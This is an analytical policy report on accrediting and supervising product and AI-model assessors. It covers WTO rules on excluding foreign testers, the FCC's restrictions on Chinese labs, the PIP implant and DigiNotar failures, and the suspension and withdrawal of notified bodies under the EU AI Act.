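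### When trade law allows exclusion

Two sets of World Trade Organization rules are relevant when a country excludes a foreign assessor. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers the testing of products, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers the assessor's own business. Under the services agreement, a country's duties depend partly on what it has promised for testing services.

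China and the FCC disagree about whether the first agreement covers conditions for accrediting assessors, and the text partly supports each side. Its definition of conformity assessment procedures includes "registration, accreditation and approval", which supports China's reading. But the duty of equal treatment in Article 5 protects suppliers of products, and Article 6 only encourages members to admit foreign assessors on equal terms. So a Chinese phone maker that had to send prototypes abroad would have a stronger complaint than the laboratory that lost its business.

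The United States has notified the WTO of its location proposal under this agreement. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice for manufacturers, gives the reference number. Notifying the WTO is not an admission of breach, but it makes it harder to argue that the agreement is irrelevant to such rules.

Article 5 also forbids procedures stricter than a country needs to be confident that products conform, given the risks if they do not. That wording suits concerns about false certificates but is a poor fit for concerns about theft, because a stolen design does not make the product any less compliant. A government concerned about theft would have to rely on the agreement's references to national security, which is a permitted reason to depart from international guides on assessment.

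If that failed, the government could turn to the security exceptions in the WTO's treaties on goods and services. These let a country take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security, including in a "war or other emergency in international relations". It is unsettled whether the goods exception also covers the agreement on technical barriers. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit trade. It decided that panels may check whether an emergency exists, but that the country has wide discretion over its response. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States does not accept that panels may review such claims.

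A country that loses a WTO case can often block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had no members since 2020. The EU has less room to do this against China because both have joined an interim appeal arrangement. An EU authority that excluded every Chinese assessor would therefore run a greater legal risk than the FCC does. It would be safer to ask applicants from every country the same questions and judge each applicant individually.

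### Retaliation and repeated tests

The more immediate harm from excluding foreign assessors is retaliation. Before the October vote, China had suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification bodies for goods that need its compulsory certificate, according to Curierul Național's *China a anunţat o serie de contramăsuri împotriva restricţiilor SUA*. China also put an American testing company, Compliance Testing LLC, on a countermeasures list and tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States. American assessors that had no part in the FCC's decisions therefore lost work.

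After the vote, China's commerce ministry threatened further measures. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that it had repeatedly offered talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the American side had responded negatively. This is one side's account, but the FCC's rule has a weakness that such an agreement would expose. Laboratories in China could qualify again unless a listed entity owned or controlled them, even though Beijing would have the same power over their staff as before.

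Replacing the lost laboratories will also be expensive. Roughly five in six devices went through laboratories in non-reciprocal economies, so the remaining laboratories would need to do about six times as much work if demand stayed the same. Global Times' *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* reports that Element, an international testing company, warned of longer waits and higher costs. Global Times is Chinese state media and Element sells testing, but American trade groups also objected to the loss of capacity. The shortage may start before 2028, because some Chinese laboratories may not renew recognition that is about to end.

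Refusing foreign test results also makes frontier AI models harder to secure. If the EU, Japan and Illinois each required a local tester for the same model, the developer would have to protect three sets of accounts and transcripts. The three jurisdictions could instead accept one tester's report and each run their own checks on the tester.

| Evidence from abroad | Ordinary certifier | Frontier tester |
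|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accept accreditation under the international arrangement | Accept, after reading earlier reports |
| Owners and funding | Signed declaration to the new authority | New review, using the home authority's file if it will share it |
| Staff | Accept the home country's checks | Ask what each check covered; repeat it for anyone who can reach a model's internals |
| Computer security | Accept a recent independent report | Joint test with the home authority |
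| Subcontractors | List of companies that hold client files | Same, with approval before work starts |

The home authority may refuse to share its file, particularly if the file contains intelligence. The new authority should then do the check itself or give the tester access only to a model's outputs. It should not assume that the home authority found nothing.

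## Monitoring assessors and withdrawing accreditation

Accreditation reflects an assessor's condition when it was checked, and that condition can change soon afterward. The owners can sell a stake, as Scale AI's shareholders did to Meta, or the engineer whose skill justified the approval can resign. An accrediting authority needs ways to notice such changes and a plan for removing an assessor without harming everyone who relied on it.

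### What to watch

| Change | How the authority finds out | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Notice before the sale closes; yearly search of company registers | Review the buyer before it gains any rights |
| Key staff | Notice when someone with sensitive access joins or leaves | Vet the newcomer; narrow the scope if a skill has gone |
| Funders | Yearly accounts, compared with developers' own payment lists | Recount each client's share of income |
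| Systems | Notice of a new cloud host or test environment | Test the new system before client material moves |
| Results that look too lenient | Pass rates compared with other assessors'; repeat tests | Re-examine a sample of files |

Requiring assessors to report changes takes the fewest resources of any monitoring method. Under Article 45 of the AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024), a notified body must report any circumstances that affect the scope or conditions of its notification. The amended Article 29, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires it to update its application documents whenever relevant changes occur. But those documents need not list shareholders, so a body could argue that its sale is not a relevant change. An authority should therefore specify which changes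 a body must report.

An assessor may hide problems instead of reporting them, so the authority also needs to repeat its original checks. A yearly search of registers and accounts would be enough for Applicant A, which certifies makers of hiring software. Applicant B, which tests frontier AI, should go through the full review again when its two-year approval ends.

### Surprise visits and repeat tests

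An inspector who arrives at Applicant A's office without warning can ask who has access to a particular client's folder that day, and can also pick a freelancer and ask them to show on a video call that their laptop is encrypted. With a week's notice, the firm could close old accounts and tidy its records first.

Repeat tests are the best check on leniency, but a small sample can easily miss it. Suppose Applicant A has wrongly certified 2 of its 20 clients. A second auditor who re-examines 5% of the files looks at only one, and has a 10% chance of picking a bad one. The chance of picking at least one bad file rises to about 45% with five files and about 76% with ten. If the auditor examines five new files each year, it reaches about 95% within three years. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad file they examine. An authority should therefore set a minimum number of files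 for small assessors, because a percentage that suits a firm with 2,000 clients yields very few files at a firm with 20.

A high pass rate is a reason to choose an assessor's files for the next sample, but alone it is only weak evidence of lenient assessment, because the assessor may have careful clients.

### The FCC's surveillance and reporting measures

The FCC's order of 30 April 2026 addresses some of the same problems for phones and routers. Certification bodies must sample products they have already certified and check that they still comply. The FCC last published the detailed procedures for this in April 2022. Certifiers were unsure whether they had to sample 5% of the certificates they issue in the same calendar year, because they cannot know the total until the year ends. In the order, the FCC left the question open and told its engineering office to address it in new procedures.

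Those procedures must also let a certifier report a manufacturer that will not supply samples or another certifier whose checks look inadequate. The office must make significant failures public. According to the order, a laboratory that submits false results may be breaking both the FCC's rule on truthful statements and the standard for testing laboratories.

The main weakness is that certifiers recheck a sample of their own certificates. A certifier that passed a bad product by mistake may catch the error the second time, but one that passed it to please a customer still has the same incentive to pass it. An AI authority should choose the sample and the second assessor itself.

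The order also creates a confidential channel for reports of rule-breaking and security concerns. The Justice Department had advised the FCC that commercial relationships can stop people from speaking up, and the FCC thought that fear of retaliation by a foreign state could have the same effect. Both problems apply to AI testers, and their profession is so small that a complaint may reveal who made it. If only four people worked on a test, the authority could inspect several tests at once to protect whoever complained. Some complaints will come from competitors and be false, so a complaint should lead to an inspection but not decide its outcome.

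After a petition from Garmin, a maker of navigation devices, the FCC also relaxed its 30-day limit for reporting changes of ownership. For a company listed on an American stock market, the 30 days will run from when the company learns of a new holder of 5% or more, because anyone can buy its shares without asking the company. This reason doesn't apply to Applicant B, an unlisted firm of 40 people that can require shareholders to announce a sale in advance.

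### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel for years while it held valid European certificates. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received its implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). TÜV Rheinland, the German testing group that served as PIP's notified body, approved the company's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. According to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, 13 checks on PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 found no breach. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

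PIP's employees hid the gel when they knew auditors were coming. The law let notified bodies visit without warning, but the European Commission's review found that none had used this power.

According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and counted TÜV Rheinland among the victims. The civil courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the fraud anyway. In February 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may not comply.

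France's highest civil court agreed that PIP's purchase records contained such a sign. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had removed its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but left the figures for approved gel unchanged. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department that November. The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, and asking the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

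TÜV Rheinland argued that matching purchases to production was complicated because PIP bought many raw materials and might have had old stock. The argument is reasonable for a year in which purchases fell, but weak for a year in which they stopped.

The litigation has produced conflicting results. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. In February 2021 the same court held it liable, accepted claims from 13,456 women and ordered a provisional payment of 3,000 euros to each (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent compensation back to be decided by a court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had counted harm from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret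 and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two more French rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise inspections when the facts called for them. By TÜV Rheinland's own count, German courts have dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions (*PIP breast implants*, 2023).

An AI authority should tell assessors which country's courts will make the final decision. As a condition of approval, it can require them to make surprise visits and compare records that should match. It can also compare the assessors' own records with other sources. If Applicant B reports running a test 2,000 times and the developer's usage log shows 300 runs, Applicant B should have to explain the difference.

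### The joint inspections of 2013

In response to PIP, the Commission and the member states agreed on a joint plan in February 2012. Teams from several countries and the Commission began to inspect medical notified bodies together, so a body's home authority no longer judged it alone. *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reports that they had inspected 12 by October 2013. The EU's database showed that four bodies had lost a designation and a fifth was suspended. Two of the five were Turkish, one was British, one was Slovak, and one was Lithuania's only medical notified body.

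The "near-50% cull" in the article's headline is true only of the bodies inspected. About 75 bodies still worked under the main medical devices directive, so the inspections had removed roughly one in twenty. The database also omitted milder penalties that would matter to a manufacturer choosing an assessor, such as a ban on taking new customers. An AI authority should publish partial restrictions as well as withdrawals.

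The voluntary programme covered 25 assessments in 23 countries by November 2014, and a 2013 regulation made joint assessments mandatory. The European Commission considers them useful for getting national authorities to apply the same criteria, though it is judging its own programme. The effect on manufacturers is less clear. According to Wired-Gov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, there was still no reliable information in June 2014 on how many surprise audits notified bodies had made or what those audits had achieved.

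The larger fall in numbers came with the stricter Medical Device Regulation. Only about 20 bodies had a designation under it when it began to apply in May 2021. In 2023 the EU gave many manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to replace their old certificates, partly because the bodies designated under the new law could not process the replacements in time.

### Suspension and withdrawal under the AI Act

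For notified bodies under the AI Act, the procedure is in Articles 36 and 37, which the 2026 amendments did not change. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36* sets out these steps:

1. If the notifying authority has sufficient reason to think that a body no longer meets Article 31 or is failing in its obligations, it must investigate without delay.
2. It tells the body its objections and lets the body respond.
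3. If the objections stand, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It informs the Commission and the other member states immediately.
4. The body must tell the providers concerned within 10 days.
5. The authority makes sure that the body's files survive, works out which certificates are affected, and reports to the Commission and the other member states within three months.
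6. It orders the body to suspend or withdraw any certificate that was "unduly issued".

The article sets no deadline for the investigation and does not mention temporarily suspending the body in the meantime. This matters most when the concern is theft, because the body could keep receiving model parameters during the investigation. The grounds for withdrawal also depend on Article 31, which does not cover ownership. A body bought by a foreign government might therefore keep its designation unless the authority could show some other failure.

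Properly issued certificates can remain valid while a notified body is suspended if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the authority confirms within one month that the certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. The second is that the authority confirms that the body will not issue or change any relevant certificates during the suspension, and states whether the body can still look after the existing ones. If the body cannot, each provider has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

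Withdrawal is harsher. Suppose the body that certified the stadium's face-matching software loses its designation on 1 March 2029:

| Date | What happens to the software company |
|---|---|
| By 11 March 2029 | The old body must tell the company |
| As soon as possible | Its national authority confirms that the software poses no risk, and another notified body accepts responsibility in writing |
| 1 December 2029 | The certificate's nine months run out, unless the national authority extends it |
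| 1 March 2030 | The new body must have finished its assessment |

The nine-month period applies only to companies that have already found a new assessor. Under a literal reading, a company that cannot find one loses its certificate at once. The dates also leave a three-month gap between the certificate's expiry and the assessment deadline. National authorities can cover this gap with three-month extensions, "which shall not exceed 12 months in total". It is unclear whether the limit applies to the extensions alone or to the certificate's whole remaining life. Under the second reading, the limit matches the assessment deadline exactly, so that is probably what legislators meant.

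A body that plans to stop work must give a year's notice. Its certificates can remain valid for another nine months if a new body takes responsibility for them in writing. The new body must carry out a full assessment before it issues new certificates.

The European Commission's *Article 37* covers cases where the national authority does not act. The Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt a body's competence or compliance, and the national authority must hand over its information on request. If the body does not meet the requirements, the Commission asks the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, after a committee of member states has considered the draft decision. None of these steps has a deadline, so a government that wants to protect its national assessor can delay the process by answering slowly.

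### How DigiNotar lost everything at once

Article 36 depends on an authority being able to tell good certificates from bad ones. In 2011, nobody could do this for DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web security certificates, including to the Dutch government.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and on 10 July created a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not warn the public. It missed the Google certificate, which an Iranian Gmail user noticed in late August. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the Google one. Whoever held that certificate could have read those people's email.

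DigiNotar had passed outside audits. Fox-IT nevertheless found a weak administrator password, out-of-date software and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

Within days, the main browser makers stopped trusting every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including the genuine ones. The intruder had controlled the servers that recorded what DigiNotar issued, so nobody could tell from the company's records how many other false certificates existed. The company was bankrupt by 20 September, about three weeks after the news broke.

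A break-in at an AI assessor need not end as DigiNotar's did. If a thief only copies Applicant A's client files, the theft harms the clients but leaves the findings unchanged. If the thief could also have changed the findings, every certificate issued while the thief had access is in doubt. An authority can usually tell these cases apart only if the assessor keeps its logs and signed results on a separate system that the intruder can't reach. Such a system could save an assessor from ending up like DigiNotar, which is a good reason to pay for it.

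### Stranded clients and the temptation to wait

Removing an assessor harms clients that did nothing wrong. Suppose a notified body with 60 AI clients loses its designation, and the three remaining bodies can each take five extra clients. The other 45 companies would have to stop selling products that may be safe. This damage is certain and immediate, while leaving a doubtful assessor in place may never cause any. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to delay withdrawal by asking for another report, and the incentive grows with the size of the assessor.

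The Dutch government faced this problem with DigiNotar, because its websites depended on the company's certificates. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates from its ban but dropped the exemption a few days later. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week at the government's request. This gave Dutch offices time to replace their certificates but left Dutch users exposed for longer than users elsewhere. The delay was defensible because it was short and had an end date.

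An authority can make withdrawal less disruptive by preparing in advance. Each assessor could name a standby assessor and keep its files in a form the standby can use. The authority could also stop an assessor from taking new clients once it holds a large share of the market, or as soon as serious doubts arise about its work. A stop during an investigation doesn't disrupt existing clients, and it keeps the number of affected clients from growing. After a withdrawal, the remaining assessors should start with the products that could do the most harm.

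The authority should also publish in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as a hidden change of owner or a refused inspection. An official applying a published rule can more easily resist pressure from a minister worried about a national champion.

### A timetable for Applicant B

Suppose Applicant B's founders sell another 40% of the firm to the holding company that the foreign state fund controls, on top of the 15% it already owns. The fund's stake now counts as 55%, and it can choose Applicant B's managers. Applicant B should have reported the sale beforehand but told nobody. An employee reports it through the confidential channel.

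| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority finds the sale in the company register and asks Applicant B to confirm it by the next day |
| 1 | It suspends access to unreleased models and internals, tells Applicant B why, and asks every developer to close the logins |
| 2 | Applicant B must preserve all its logs and list the client material it still holds |
| 10 | Applicant B answers in writing and at a hearing |
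| 20 | The authority decides |
| 30 | It tells developers which past reports still stand |
| 50 | The deadline for an appeal passes; the suspension stays in force during any appeal |
| 90 | It publishes the effects of the withdrawal, without confidential details |
| 270 | Any doubtful report that no other tester has confirmed loses its status |

These limits are judgement calls, though the 90-day and 270-day stages are loosely based on Article 36. The first steps are much faster than anything in the AI Act because a new owner could ask for clients' test results on its first day. Suspending Applicant B before the hearing is harsh if the report turns out to be wrong, but the authority can restore a login in an hour and cannot undo a leak to a foreign government.

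Applicant B could still save its approval on day 20. A proxy agreement, in which independent people vote the owner's shares, would now be suitable, though it was excessive when the fund held a minority. If the fund refuses the agreement, or if Applicant B's managers deliberately concealed the sale, the authority should withdraw the approval. If Applicant B had reported the sale in advance, the two sides could have negotiated the agreement before the sale closed, and testing could have continued.

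The review of past reports should go back to when the fund began to gain influence, which may be months before the sale. French courts also had difficulty fixing a date in the PIP case. The Aix judges thought TÜV Rheinland should have spotted the fraud in November 2004, while the Paris appeal court limited its liability to the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The authority should ask Applicant B when talks with the holding company began and have a second tester repeat the decisive tests in every report since that date. Earlier reports can stand unless a random sample of them turns up errors.

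If a developer had planned to release a model on day 15 and wants Applicant B to finish its test, the authority should refuse. The developer can bring in another tester, or release the model and state publicly that the outside test is incomplete.

Applicant B's engineers still have scarce skills and may have done nothing wrong. If they move to another accredited tester, the authority should accept their existing vetting after asking each of them about any contact with the fund. It should also copy the logs before deleting Applicant B's access, because a developer may need them years later to find out what the new owner saw.
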